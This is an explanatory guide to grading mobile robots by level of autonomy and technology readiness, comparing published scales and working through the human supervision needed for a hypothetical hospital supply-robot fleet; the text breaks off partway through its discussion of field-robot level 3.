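# Autonomy and Technology Readiness Levels for Mobile Robots, and the Human Supervision They Call For

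## What is being graded: the robot's independence and its maturity

A mobile robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves through them under its own power. Ground robots travel on wheels, tracks or legs. Some mobile robots carry goods across warehouse floors with nobody steering. Others approach a suspected bomb while a technician drives them from a safe distance.

Two grades describe a mobile robot. Its level of autonomy measures how much of a task it does without a person, in a stated place. Its technology readiness level, or TRL, measures how far tests and use have proven its technology, on a scale from 1 (a basic principle on paper) to 9 (routine operation). Both affect how closely people must watch the robot. People can easily confuse the two, because a robot that drives itself looks more finished than one with a person at the controls.

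The example used throughout is an imaginary hospital with six wheeled robots that carry supplies between its buildings. Each works ten hours a day, for a total of 60 robot hours a day when all six are out. They share paths and corridors with patients, visitors and staff, ride in lifts, and cross one road. Pedestrians step out without warning, but a slow robot can usually just stop for them. To use a lift, the robot must call a second machine, then enter and leave it while people want the same space. A robot that stops on the road crossing creates a hazard.

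### The machine and the people around it

Anyone checking another person's grading will find that standards bodies define basic terms differently. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy" and counts a teleoperated arm only as a "robotic device". The draft of the next edition, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), defines a mobile robot as one that can travel under its own control. Read strictly, that excludes a machine that a person steers the whole time, yet the draft lists bomb disposal among its examples of teleoperating a robot. The definition in *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), a proposal for lawmakers from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, requires only that the machine cross its surroundings under its own power. This wider definition works better for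 grading because a scale of autonomy needs a bottom level, and a machine with a person at the controls belongs there.

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot from a distance in real time. That person is an operator, as is anyone else who drives the robot or gives it direct commands. A supervisor oversees one or more robots that drive themselves, and steps in when needed. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US transport department, similarly distinguishes between remote driving, where a distant person drives the road vehicle, and remote assistance, where the vehicle's own system keeps control and the person helps it to decide or to plan a path. The European Union's new machinery rules also provide for a supervisor of autonomous machines. According to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, which summarises the rules for makers of farm machinery, the machine must send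 the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it.

"Operator" can mean something different elsewhere. ISO defines an operator as someone who starts, monitors and stops the robot's intended operation, which would also cover the supervisor. In FAME's *Remote intervention operator* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, a person with that title must not drive the vehicle. So when a supplier offers "one operator for six robots", the hospital should ask whether that person will be steering, since nobody can steer six robots at once.

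One person can be both supervisor and operator during a shift. A supervisor who takes the controls to steer a robot round a parked ambulance is its operator until the robot drives itself again. The system's design determines which role a person has. In *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, ISO and SAE International (2021) give the example of a driver who uses automatic cruise control and stops watching the road. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the role. Similarly, if the hospital robot's design relies on a supervisor to watch the crossing, a week in which nobody watched and nothing happened does not raise the robot's level of autonomy.

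An intervention is any unplanned human act, whether remote or by hand, that the robot needs in order to continue safely or at all. Planned work does not count. For driverless fleets, ISO and SAE International list routine work such as checking that vehicles are fit for service, sending them out, and maintaining them. Similarly, a porter who loads linen onto a hospital robot is doing planned work, but one who frees its wheel from the gap at the lift door has intervened, even if it took five seconds and nobody recorded it.

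### Where the robot works, and what happens when it cannot go on

A robot's operating domain is the set of places, weather, traffic and tasks for which its makers have designed and tested it. People who work on road vehicles use the term "operational design domain", which the British standards body BSI defines in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) as the conditions under which a system is designed to function, including any limits of geography, environment or time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. That definition covers only design. A definition used for grading should also include testing, since a maker can design a robot for snow without ever having driven it in snow.

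People can check a vehicle against a written domain. Under guidance from the University of York on assuring autonomous systems, developers must show that the vehicle operates safely inside the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. If they cannot show that it is safe enough, they may have to narrow the domain. A hospital could do this quickly, for instance by keeping its robots off the outdoor paths when there is ice.

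The fallback is whatever brings the robot to a safe state when it cannot go on, whether that is the robot's own system or a person. ISO and SAE International treat driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system can be capable of one without the other. For example, a car may do all the driving on a motorway but still depend on someone in the seat to take over when a sensor fails. ISO and SAE also withhold the higher level from a system that can reach a safe stop by itself in only some of the circumstances within its domain that call for one.

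Suppose a hospital robot pulls over when it loses its position in a corridor, but freezes if the same thing happens while crossing a road. In corridor trials, it would appear to have its own fallback. For the route as a whole, the fallback is a person, who must be able to reach the crossing or the controls in time to help.

### Two separate questions

The level of autonomy describes how much the robot does alone. ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks, based on the robot's current state and what it senses, without human intervention. Researchers mostly use the word in that sense. For *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 papers and found 235 that stated or implied a definition of autonomy. In 178 of those, autonomy meant how little a human operator intervenes while the robot runs.

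Kim and colleagues think this is too narrow and propose six forms of autonomy, some of which concern how much of a mind the robot appears to have. The narrow sense is the useful one for deciding on supervision because it is about what people have to do. Their point that the robot's and the person's shares of the work need not add up to a fixed total still applies, though. Their example is a drone swarm, which pursues goals actively but still needs a lot of human involvement. Clever onboard planning is therefore weak evidence that a robot will need little supervision.

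Readiness is a separate measure of how well proven the robot is. *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to NASA's systems engineering handbook, describes a readiness level at its most basic as a description of performance history. Assessors determine the level by establishing what the technology has demonstrated and under what conditions. They do not consider who was steering, so a robot with no independence can reach the top of the scale if it has done its real job in its real surroundings. A high level does not certify that the robot is safe. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), from the office that audits US federal spending, warns that these assessments identify technology risk so that somebody can deal with it, but do not eliminate it.

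Four robots show that the two answers vary independently.

The TALON is a tracked robot for bomb disposal. Witherspoon (2016), in *EOD Soldiers operate TALON Robot*, shows US soldiers training with it and describes it as remotely operated. In *TALON® Medium-Sized Tactical Robot*, its maker QinetiQ dates it to 2000 and reports that armies, police and rescue services use it widely. QinetiQ has an interest in saying so, but Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps use new T7 robots* (2026) also reports that Marine bomb disposal units have used TALONs for years in deployed environments. The same article finds that this older class of robot gives up lifting power and reach for portability. This trade-off doesn't count against the TALON's maturity, because people who use a mature robot know its limits as well as its strengths.

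Suppose a small firm has built a tracked robot for inspecting flooded tunnels. A person steers it over a new kind of radio link, and so far it has driven only around the firm's yard. It is no more autonomous than the TALON, but nobody yet knows how the link will work underground.

Warehouse robots are a familiar example of proven machines that drive themselves on a fixed site. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, wheeled robots dominate warehouse and logistics work, and the mobile ones find their own way around obstacles. The foundation still classes them as "low autonomy" because people specify in advance every sequence of actions the robot can carry out. They would rank much higher on a scale based on who steers. Because the grade depends on the scale, it makes sense to agree on a scale before debating the grade.

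The last case is a hypothetical four-legged prototype meant to deliver parcels along city pavements. It picks its own route and footing, and it has made thirty trips, each with an engineer walking behind. It may well do more on its own than any warehouse robot, but it has almost no track record.

The TALON and the parcel robot each take up one person's full attention, but for different reasons that a staffing plan would not show. More testing may one day free the engineer who walks behind the parcel robot prototype, but the technician who drives the TALON will be needed unless it gets a different control system.

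### A grade belongs to a robot, a task and a place

To say that a robot model is fully autonomous or at TRL 9 doesn't mean much unless you specify the task and the place.

The Foundation for American Innovation treats autonomy as a property of the control system, so the same hardware can have a different level of autonomy when it runs different software. One control system can also have several levels at once. ISO and SAE International give each feature of a driving system its own level and, where one applies, its own domain. A vehicle's level at any moment therefore depends on the feature in use. A hospital robot might drive itself along the corridors but have an operator steer it across the road. A single grade for the whole robot would overstate its autonomy at the crossing or understate it indoors.

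ISO likewise refers to evaluating the degree of autonomy "for a particular application". Huang and Messina measure autonomy along three axes in the framework for unmanned systems published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two of those axes are the difficulty of the task and the difficulty of the surroundings. A robot that crosses an empty hall unaided has therefore shown less autonomy than one that crosses the same hall unaided at visiting time.

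Readiness is tied to place at least as closely. NASA has a rule for "heritage systems", equipment with a good record that engineers now want to use in another way. If the architecture and the environment have changed, the technology drops from TRL 9 to TRL 5 at first, though closer analysis may show that old and new are similar enough for a 6 or a 7. GAO also says that a technology with a successful past may need reassessment when its use or environment changes.

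A warehouse robot's years of good service can mislead a hospital that orders one, because the robot worked on level floors, among trained staff, with no roads. Parts of that record may transfer, such as the reliability of the motors and batteries, but how the robot behaves around someone on crutches is still unknown.

A usable grade therefore includes all three things. "Drives itself with closed supply boxes between the main building and the laboratory, indoors and on paved paths, in daylight, without ice" is clumsy, but another person can check it. If the software, load or route changes, the old grade no longer describes the robot the hospital is using.

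### The order of work

Grading comes before staffing, and within the grading the order matters as well. The level of autonomy has to come before the count of interventions, because it settles what counts as one. Where an operator steers the whole way, steering is the plan, and a tally of every touch on the controls would say nothing about how well the robot works. For the hospital the work runs as follows:

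1. Choose a scale of autonomy that fits slow ground robots among pedestrians.
2. Place the robots on it, with separate grades for the corridors, the lifts and the crossing if they differ.
3. Count interventions, including the quick ones by passing staff.
4. Judge readiness from what the robots have done, and where they did it.
5. Find out what the robots still need people for, whether that is driving, fallback, or watching for failures that nobody has seen yet.
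6. Set the supervision: how many people, how near, and how attentive.
7. Check the law and the safety standards, which may require more people than the grades suggest.
8. Revise the grades and the supervision when the robots, their task or their route changes, and when the count of interventions moves in either direction.

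## Choosing a scale of autonomy

Published scales put similar warehouse robots at very different levels. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) gives a warehouse robot that finds its own way and manages stock inside a fenced site as an example of level 4 on a scale that ends at 5. The Foundation for American Innovation classes such robots as only "low autonomy". In *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, a market analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues (2025) mention the mobile robots that move goods inside electronics factories under Level 0, the lowest level on their scale.

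All three could be right, because they grade different things. Mirsky grades how freely a machine makes decisions without a human teammate, the foundation grades who plans the robot's movements, and Knuhtsen and colleagues grade what robots can do well enough to be sold.

### Who makes the decision

The oldest scale still in common use comes from undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance to search for objects and recover them. They set out ten ways for a person and a computer to divide a job:

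1. The person does everything up to the point of handing the job to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
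7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

A hospital robot that waits at the kerb until the supervisor approves the crossing is at level 5. If it announces that it will cross in ten seconds unless the supervisor stops it, it is at level 6. If the supervisor is on the phone and does not respond, the robot stays at the kerb at level 5 but crosses at level 6.

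Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the robot tells the person afterwards. The scale also doesn't measure competence. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz point out in *Autonomy Reconsidered* that it assumes the machine is capable and describes a relationship, namely who is responsible for starting an action, ending it or intervening in it. A robot that repeatedly drives into door frames could be at level 10, provided it never has to ask or report.

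Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, reworded the lower levels of the scale, and many later works copy their version. In it, the computer narrows the choice to a few options at level 3 and suggests a single one at level 4. A computer that recommends one route is therefore at level 3 in the 1978 wording and level 4 in the 2000 wording.

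Their larger change was to replace a system's single grade with four, each from low to high, for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. At the road crossing, a hospital robot might gather most of the information itself (high), analyse it moderately well (medium), leave the decision to the supervisor (low), and do all the steering (high).

Parasuraman and colleagues built the model to help designers choose which functions to automate, and how far. They evaluate automation first by its effects on a person's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They argue that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a supervisor who approves forty crossings a day without incident may start to approve them without looking, and a grade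 given to the robot would not show this change.

### Adding the task and the surroundings

A washing machine needs no human help during a wash, yet few people would call it highly autonomous. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) use this example in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* to explain why ALFUS has three axes. The document came out of 17 workshops, which were at first mainly for US government bodies and their contractors, and its examples tend to be military.

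Human independence is the axis that corresponds to a level of autonomy. Its measures include the share of a mission during which people interact with the machine, the share of the plan they prepare beforehand, and how detailed their commands are, from assigning a whole mission to controlling single motors. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks, the choices open to the machine, and how much it must replan.

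The central measure of environmental complexity is the number of moves a robot could make divided by the number that would serve its task. In the middle of an open field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If no move would serve the task, the ratio is infinite. The ratio doesn't capture how hard the right move is to carry out, so Huang and colleagues add a grade for difficulty. They suggest "highly restrictive" for a bridge only about 5 per cent wider than the vehicle. For a hospital robot 60 centimetres wide, the equivalent would be a 63-centimetre gap between two people standing in a lift doorway.

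The score on each axis is a weighted average of the individual measures. In one worked example, a subtask scores 6 on a measure with weight 1 and 8 on a measure with weight 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

Anyone checking such a score should look at the divisor, which here is the number of measures. An ordinary weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and gives 7.1. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the weights must add up to a fixed total, so two assessors can agree about everything the robot does and still differ by most of a level. They also warn that averaging is sometimes inappropriate. If a machine perceives its surroundings poorly, its low score for perception should stand, because good tactics cannot make up for it.

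A reference table describes some points on the scale of human independence. At 0, a person steers by remote control. At 1, the person makes the decisions, supplies waypoints (the intermediate points of a route), and spends 66 to 95 per cent of the time working with the machine. At 4, the person approves decisions and spends 36 to 65 per cent of the time working with it. At 7, the person sets broad goals and the share falls to 6 to 35 per cent. At 10, there is almost no human interaction. Users define the levels in between. Many of the other measures had no finished scale in 2007, so an ALFUS grade is only as precise as the definitions its user supplies.

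### A scale for robots that work with people

Beer, Fisk and Rogers published a scale specifically for robots in 2014, in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. They divide a task into sensing, planning and acting, and grade the robot by who does each part:

1. Manual: the person does everything.
2. Teleoperation: the person senses and plans, and the robot helps to carry out the action.
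3. Assisted teleoperation: the person steers, but the robot steps in when necessary, for instance to avoid an obstacle.
4. Batch processing: the person sets the goal and the plan, and the robot carries them out.
5. Decision support: both work out plans, the person chooses one, and the robot carries it out.
6. Shared control with human initiative: the robot senses, plans and acts, while the person monitors it and may give it new goals or plans.
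7. Shared control with robot initiative: the robot does the whole task, but calls on the person when it gets into difficulty.
8. Executive control: the person gives a general goal, such as a destination, and the robot does the rest.
9. Supervisory control: the robot does the whole task, while a person watches continuously and can override it.
10. Full autonomy: the robot does the whole task without a person.

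Mirsky credits Beer and colleagues with ten levels that begin with manual control and action support and pass through "rigid system" to full automation, but Endsley and Kaber published those levels in 1999. The two lists overlap enough to be confused. Batch processing, for example, is third in Endsley and Kaber's list and fourth in Beer's. A grading should therefore give the level's name as well as its number.

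Beer's scale ranks robots by their share of the sensing, planning and acting, and the human attention they need does not fall steadily as the rank rises. For example, a robot under supervisory control, which a person watches all the time, ranks above one under executive control, which needs only a destination.

### Driving and fallback on the road

The best-known scale is J3016, the number under which SAE International publishes the taxonomy of driving automation that it shares with ISO. The scale grades a driving feature by the role its design gives to the person and to the system. In simplified form, its six levels are:

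| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Does not apply |
| 1, driver assistance | Shared | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person, when the system requests it | Limited |
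| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The person's work changes most between levels 2 and 3, because at level 3 they may stop watching the road. At level 4 they are no longer the fallback. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reported that the 2021 revision clarified the boundary between levels 3 and 4 in particular, including the role of the "fallback-ready user", who must be able to take over at level 3. Level 5 differs from level 4 only in having an unlimited domain. A hospital robot that worked perfectly on its campus for twenty years would still be at level 4, because it was designed to work only there.

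SAE bases its J3016 levels only on functions that a system performs continuously. Automatic emergency braking doesn't raise the level, because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. If an operator steers a hospital robot and the robot brakes automatically to avoid hitting someone, it would be at level 0 under J3016 but at the third level, assisted teleoperation, on Beer's scale.

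The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current. ISO/SAE began work on a successor in August 2023, and it is now a committee draft. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the chair of the J3016 committee compares J3016 to a constitution, with other standards supplying more detailed definitions.

J3016 only partly fits the hospital. It covers motor vehicles on publicly accessible roads, which SAE takes to include roads on private campuses that admit the public. The hospital's road would therefore qualify, but its corridors and lifts would not, and a knee-high supply robot is not really a motor vehicle. A supplier who advertises "SAE level 4" for such a robot is using an analogy, which can help if the supplier also states the domain and the fallback.

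### Two recent proposals

The Foundation for American Innovation's three classes, published in July 2026, depend on a distinction between motions, actions and tasks. Reaching, closing a gripper and lifting are motions, and together they form the action "pick up". Several actions make up a task, such as stocking a shelf.

In a non-autonomous robot, people plan both the motions and the actions. A low-autonomy robot plans its own motions and adapts them to what it senses, but people have specified every possible sequence of actions. A high-autonomy robot also plans the sequence of actions. The foundation gives the example of a robot that is told to load the dishwasher and determines which items to pick up and where to put them in the rack.

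These classes are easy to apply to software, and legislators can use them to regulate a control system, a machine capable of running it, or both together. But they are a poor guide to how much supervision a robot needs. The non-autonomous class includes robots that a person steers in real time, which take up the operator's whole attention, as well as robots that repeat a fixed program and may need no attention for hours.

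Knuhtsen and colleagues designed their scale for buyers and investors. At Level 0, robots repeat programmed motions in surroundings that engineers have arranged for them. Level 1 robots recognise and pick up varied objects, Level 2 robots find their way through the open world, Level 3 robots do simple manual work, and Level 4 robots do delicate work that depends on a sense of force and weight. The boundaries between levels are based on what is commercially viable, so a laboratory demonstration doesn't count for much. In July 2025 the analysts placed Level 2 in early production, mostly for inspection, Level 3 in early pilots, and Level 4 in research.

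Such a scale is useful for learning what the market offers, though its notes on deployment go out of date quickly. When used to grade a single robot, it combines independence, maturity and manipulation skill, which a hospital needs to assess separately. For example, a supply robot without an arm could never pass Level 2, however well it drove.

### Grading the hospital robots

To apply the scales, the hospital has to describe exactly what its robots do. Suppose a porter enters a destination and the robot drives there along corridors and paths, pulling over if it loses its position. It can call a lift and get in. If people keep filling the lift, it waits beside the doors and signals the supervisor, who sends it to another. At the road, it stops at the kerb. The supervisor checks the traffic through the robot's cameras, tells it to go, and watches for cars until it reaches the other side, because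 the robot often fails to detect fast ones.

On a 20-minute trip, the robot spends 16 minutes in corridors and on paths without help. It spends two and a half minutes at lifts, where the supervisor is busy for half a minute, and one and a half minutes at the road, where the supervisor is busy throughout.

| Scale | Corridors and paths | Lifts | Road crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer's ten levels | 8, executive control | 7, shared control with robot initiative | 5, decision support |
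| ALFUS, human independence by share of time (0–10) | Near 10 | About 7 | 0 or 1 |
| J3016, by analogy (0–5) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Three classes by who plans | Low autonomy | Low autonomy | Low autonomy |

Beer's levels distinguish the corridors, the lifts and the road because the supervisor has a different role in planning at each. In the corridors, the only human input to the plan is the porter's choice of destination. At the lifts, the supervisor supplies a new plan when the robot signals for one, and at the road, the supervisor decides when the robot goes.

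Under J3016, the lifts have the same level as the corridors because the robot still does all the driving and waits in a safe place when it is stuck. A supervisor who advises it on which lift to use is not driving it. The crossing is only at level 2 because a person is watching for traffic. Better detection of cars would raise it to level 3, with the supervisor needed only to rescue a robot that froze halfway. It would reach level 4 if the robot could always get itself off the road.

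The average ALFUS figure for the trip hides how much supervision the robot needs at the crossing, the place that matters most. Over the whole trip, the supervisor is busy for 2 minutes in 20, or 10 per cent, which corresponds to level 7. At the crossing alone, the figure is 100 per cent, which would put the robot at the same level as machines that people steer by remote control. That rating is too low because the robot steers itself, and level 4, where a person approves decisions, fits better. An assessor has to decide which measure should count for more and write down the reason.

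ALFUS also needs grades for the task and the surroundings. Carrying closed boxes between known addresses is simple, perhaps a 3 or 4 for mission complexity. The surroundings might rate 4 in a quiet corridor and 7 on the road. The robots are least independent where the surroundings are hardest, and only separate scores show this.

A scale based on who does the planning gives the robot the same class along the whole route, because the robot plans its own motions everywhere and people have specified the order of corridor, lift, road and delivery. The class would stay the same even if the supervisor stopped watching the crossing.

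### The case against levels, and the replies

In July 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, urged the department to abandon levels of autonomy. It had reviewed many of the department-funded studies of these levels and found them of little help to designers. The task force objected that levels focus attention on the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and the person work together. It also objected that levels suggest a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, although a person may handle one function while the computer handles another. And it warned that developers who treat the scale as a roadmap tend to add specific functions without making the whole system more resilient.

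The task force proposed replacing levels with three ways of looking at a design: which person or computer does which part of the thinking at each rank of command, how that division changes during a mission, and what the design gives up to gain its advantages. For example, a design may be more precise in familiar situations but more brittle in unfamiliar ones. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) took this framework as the starting point for the department's research on autonomy.

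Bradshaw and colleagues criticized the idea more broadly in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). The myths they list include the beliefs that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels give a sound scientific basis for development plans. As Goodrich and colleagues report, Bradshaw's group separates self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A hospital robot that could cross the road safely but has to wait for permission is self-sufficient without being self-directed. A robot that has permission to cross but can't detect fast cars has the opposite combination, which is dangerous, yet a scale based on permission would rate it higher.

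Kaber, who helped write the 1999 list, later questioned the evidence for what such models predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, largely agree. They accept that these models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research to move from artificial tasks to problems in real workplaces. These doubts are a good reason not to infer a supervisor's alertness from a robot's level of autonomy.

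One way to answer the complaint that a machine can be at several levels at once is to grade each function separately, though this makes the grading longer. Parasuraman and colleagues had done so twelve years before the Defense Science Board's report, and the idea came up at the first ALFUS workshop, in July 2003. *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, by Huang, Messina and Albus, describes an illustration from that workshop in which one vehicle gets a 5 for mobility, a 3 for reconnaissance and a 4 for communication. J3016 likewise assigns its level to the feature in use.

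Another response is to grade autonomy by context, and ALFUS is the fullest attempt to do so. Its developers share some of the critics' distrust of total scores. They note that machines scoring 5, 5 and 5, or 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6 on the three axes would all total 15 but have little in common. Most of the group thought a single index was too simple.

Goodrich and colleagues try to measure ability directly. They take all the courses of events that a robot's program can produce within a time limit, its behaviour potential, and the subset that reach the goal, its success potential:

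fulfilment = size of success potential / size of behaviour potential

If every possible start leads to a delivery on time, fulfilment is 1 and the robot needs no help. Fulfilment fills the gap in scales that describe only what a robot is permitted to do, but it brings back the problem of the washing machine. A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool also scores 1, as Goodrich and colleagues acknowledge, though its range of behaviour is tiny. Nobody can list every possible course of events for a robot among pedestrians, so in practice the hospital would have to estimate the ratio from trials.

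The most practical argument for a numbered scale is that people want one. At the 2003 workshop, some participants preferred named modes of operation because numbers imply equal steps. Others said that soldiers relate better to numbers, and the group settled on a scale up to 10. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar demand for the J3016 levels. Buyers take them into account, and manufacturers and policymakers use them to communicate, although the terms do not always match what these groups understand or need. The study concludes that a clearly better taxonomy would be difficult to propose.

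The critics are right that levels of autonomy are a poor basis for roadmaps and for predicting human behaviour. Their objections are much weaker when a level is assigned to one function in one place and the assessor states what the person does there.

### Which scale for which decision

The three ALFUS axes are good headings for comparing offers, as long as the buyer doesn't add up the scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap, on any axis, between what a mission requires and what the machine can do. The hospital can describe its task, its surroundings and the supervisor time it can spare, then look for that gap in each offer. It should also ask every supplier the J3016 question of who provides the fallback, which is hard to answer vaguely.

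The four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues are more useful to designers. At the crossing, the robot steers well enough but detects cars badly, so the supervisor has to be there. Engineers who want to free the supervisor should work on detection, because a better route planner would make no difference.

Lawmakers need definitions that a court can apply. For ground robots, the foundation's classes are short and refer to software features. For road vehicles, J3016 already supplies the vocabulary, and the foundation excludes motor vehicles from its definition of a robot. The foundation's classes are still a proposal, so the hospital cannot use them to determine its legal duties.

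No scale of autonomy shows how many people a shift needs. Knuhtsen and colleagues report one technician for every 12 to 20 robots at Level 0, the least autonomous level, because factories fence those robots in and arrange everything around them. The far more capable hospital robot needs a person dedicated to it whenever it crosses the road. A scale that grades field robots by the time between interventions comes closer to measuring the supervisor's workload, but it doesn't show what kind of help the robots need.

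For slow robots among pedestrians, it is most useful to give Beer's level for each part of the route and to answer J3016's questions about who watches the surroundings and who provides the fallback. The entry for the crossing would read "decision support; the supervisor watches the traffic and is the fallback". This shows whoever draws up the rota that a supervisor must be free each time a robot reaches the kerb, and that two robots should not cross at once.

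## Telling the lower levels apart

Chowdhary, Soman and Driggs-Campbell devised a scale for field robots based on how long they can work before a person has to step in. Their examples are small farm robots that drive between rows of maize, but the levels describe the person's job, so they apply just as well to a hospital corridor. According to No-Till Farmer, they kept the levels separate from technical specifications so that buyers could compare different types of robot. Chowdhary and Soman founded EarthSense, which sells a crop-scanning robot called TerraSentia, so they have a commercial interest in how buyers judge such machines.

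The short form of the scale appears on a slide by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, in *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*. A web page called *Levels of Autonomy for Robots* has a longer version, which cites the researchers' own *Levels of Autonomy for Field Robots*. Together they give this picture:

| Level | What the robot does alone | What the person does | Where the person is | Time between interventions |
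|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual teleoperation | Carries out commands | Steers | At the controls | Does not apply |
| 1, hands off | Holds a path and does simple reactive tasks | Watches constantly | Within sight of the robot | 5 minutes |
| 2, eyes off | Follows a route and avoids most obstacles | Checks on one or two robots and rescues them | On site | 1 hour |
| 3, mind off | Copes with many unusual situations | Oversees many robots, swaps batteries, makes repairs | Usually on site | 8 hours |
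| 4, monitoring off | Also fetches new batteries and makes minor repairs | Occasionally helps from a distance | Off site | 3 days |
| 5, development off | Also learns from its own and other robots' experience | Rarely steps in | Off site | No fixed figure |

The slogans can cause confusion because people also use them for cars, with different level numbers. Trimble, which sells autonomy for off-road machines, puts "hands off" at level 2, "eyes off" at level 3 and "mind off" at level 4 of the car scale. A supplier who offers a "level 2" robot should say which scale they are using.

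### Levels 0 and 1: letting go of the controls

At level 0 an operator does all the driving, either from beside the robot or remotely. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remote driving over rough ground, distinguishes direct, safeguarded and shared-control teleoperation from supervised autonomy, and notes that real systems often blend them. The field-robot scale has no such subdivisions. A hospital robot that moves only while the operator is using the joystick belongs at level 0, even if it brakes automatically to avoid walls.

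A robot reaches level 1 when it can hold a path. A TerraSentia robot does this with a camera. For each frame, software estimates the robot's angle to the crop row and its distance from the row, then corrects the steering. A hospital robot could do the same with the walls of a corridor. The person no longer steers but has to stay close enough to take over at any moment. In a common example, a GPS-guided tractor follows a programmed path while someone sits in the cab in case something unexpected happens.

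One way to test this boundary is to have the operator put the controller down for five minutes while the robot drives. At 0.9 metres per second, a brisk speed for a small robot, it would cover 270 metres, so a loop of corridors works better than a single corridor. The next step is to push the robot slightly off course. *Utilizing Ground Based Rover Technology Across Fields* (Chowdhary, 2022) describes a "kick test" in which someone kicks a robot as it drives between the plants to see whether it returns to its line. The push also shows whether a robot is only replaying recorded wheel movements, since such a robot would carry on in the wrong direction.

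A robot can navigate by itself nearly all the time and still be at level 1. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), walking robots that surveyed woodland did so for more than 90 per cent of the mission time. The interventions were mostly short, and they clustered in certain parts of the missions. In *Autonomous Forest Inventory with Legged Robots* (2024), an earlier account of such surveys in Finland and the UK, a safety operator followed the robot with a remote control. The operator had to walk the whole route to be there for the few difficult stretches.

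Evaluators can also grade such a robot too low. Researchers often follow a prototype out of caution or to see what it does, so their presence doesn't prove that the robot needs them. The grade should depend on whether the robot could have operated without them.

### Level 2: looking away

A level 2 robot can go out of sight. It follows waypoints and avoids most obstacles, while the person stays on site and may do other work nearby. The slogan "eyes off" exaggerates the person's freedom, because according to the full description they should still monitor the robot in case it needs rescuing. They have to find out when it has stopped, even though they no longer have to see every movement.

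At this level, the robot can also judge what lies ahead. In a 2022 poster for the same project as the slide, Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues describe a model that predicts where the robot can physically drive, so that its planner can avoid ground where it would get stuck. On a farm, this includes recognizing leaves that the robot can push through. Chowdhary explains that a laser scanner has trouble telling them from solid obstacles, and that cameras do better. This skill is much less useful in a hospital, where a robot that pushes through a hanging bedsheet might hit a patient behind it.

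Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, explain that the person has to stay nearby because fallen plants and dense weeds can block a narrow row, and nobody can clear them remotely. Cheap robots may also lack the sensors or radio bandwidth to send the detailed images a remote driver needs. A hospital has better wireless coverage than a maize field, but someone still has to be there to free a wheel caught in the gap at a lift door.

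For the test, the supervisor leaves for an hour at visiting time and takes a phone. A second person follows the robot with an emergency stop and records when and where it needs help, but does not otherwise intervene, even when the robot hesitates. The robot passes if it harms nobody, deals with ordinary obstacles, and waits somewhere harmless when it is stuck. One successful hour is enough to show that the supervisor could leave on that occasion, but not to establish an average.

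Watching the robot through a camera counts as watching it. The hospital's road crossing is therefore at level 1, even though the supervisor sits indoors and may be 200 metres away.

### Level 3: waiting for a call

One person can look after many robots only if the robots solve common problems themselves and report the rest. Chowdhary describes a robot whose wheels were caked with mud. It missed its turn into a row, detected the mistake, backed up and tried again. If it had been unable to do this, a supervisor would have had to walk over and straighten it. *Lessons from Deploying CropFollow++* (2024), which is about robots that sow cover crops between rows of maize, also treats detecting a crash and recovering from it as essential.

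Calling for help is harder, because the robot first has to detect that something is wrong. It can easily measure that it has stopped moving, but it may detect no sign of trouble when it is driving the wrong way with high confidence.

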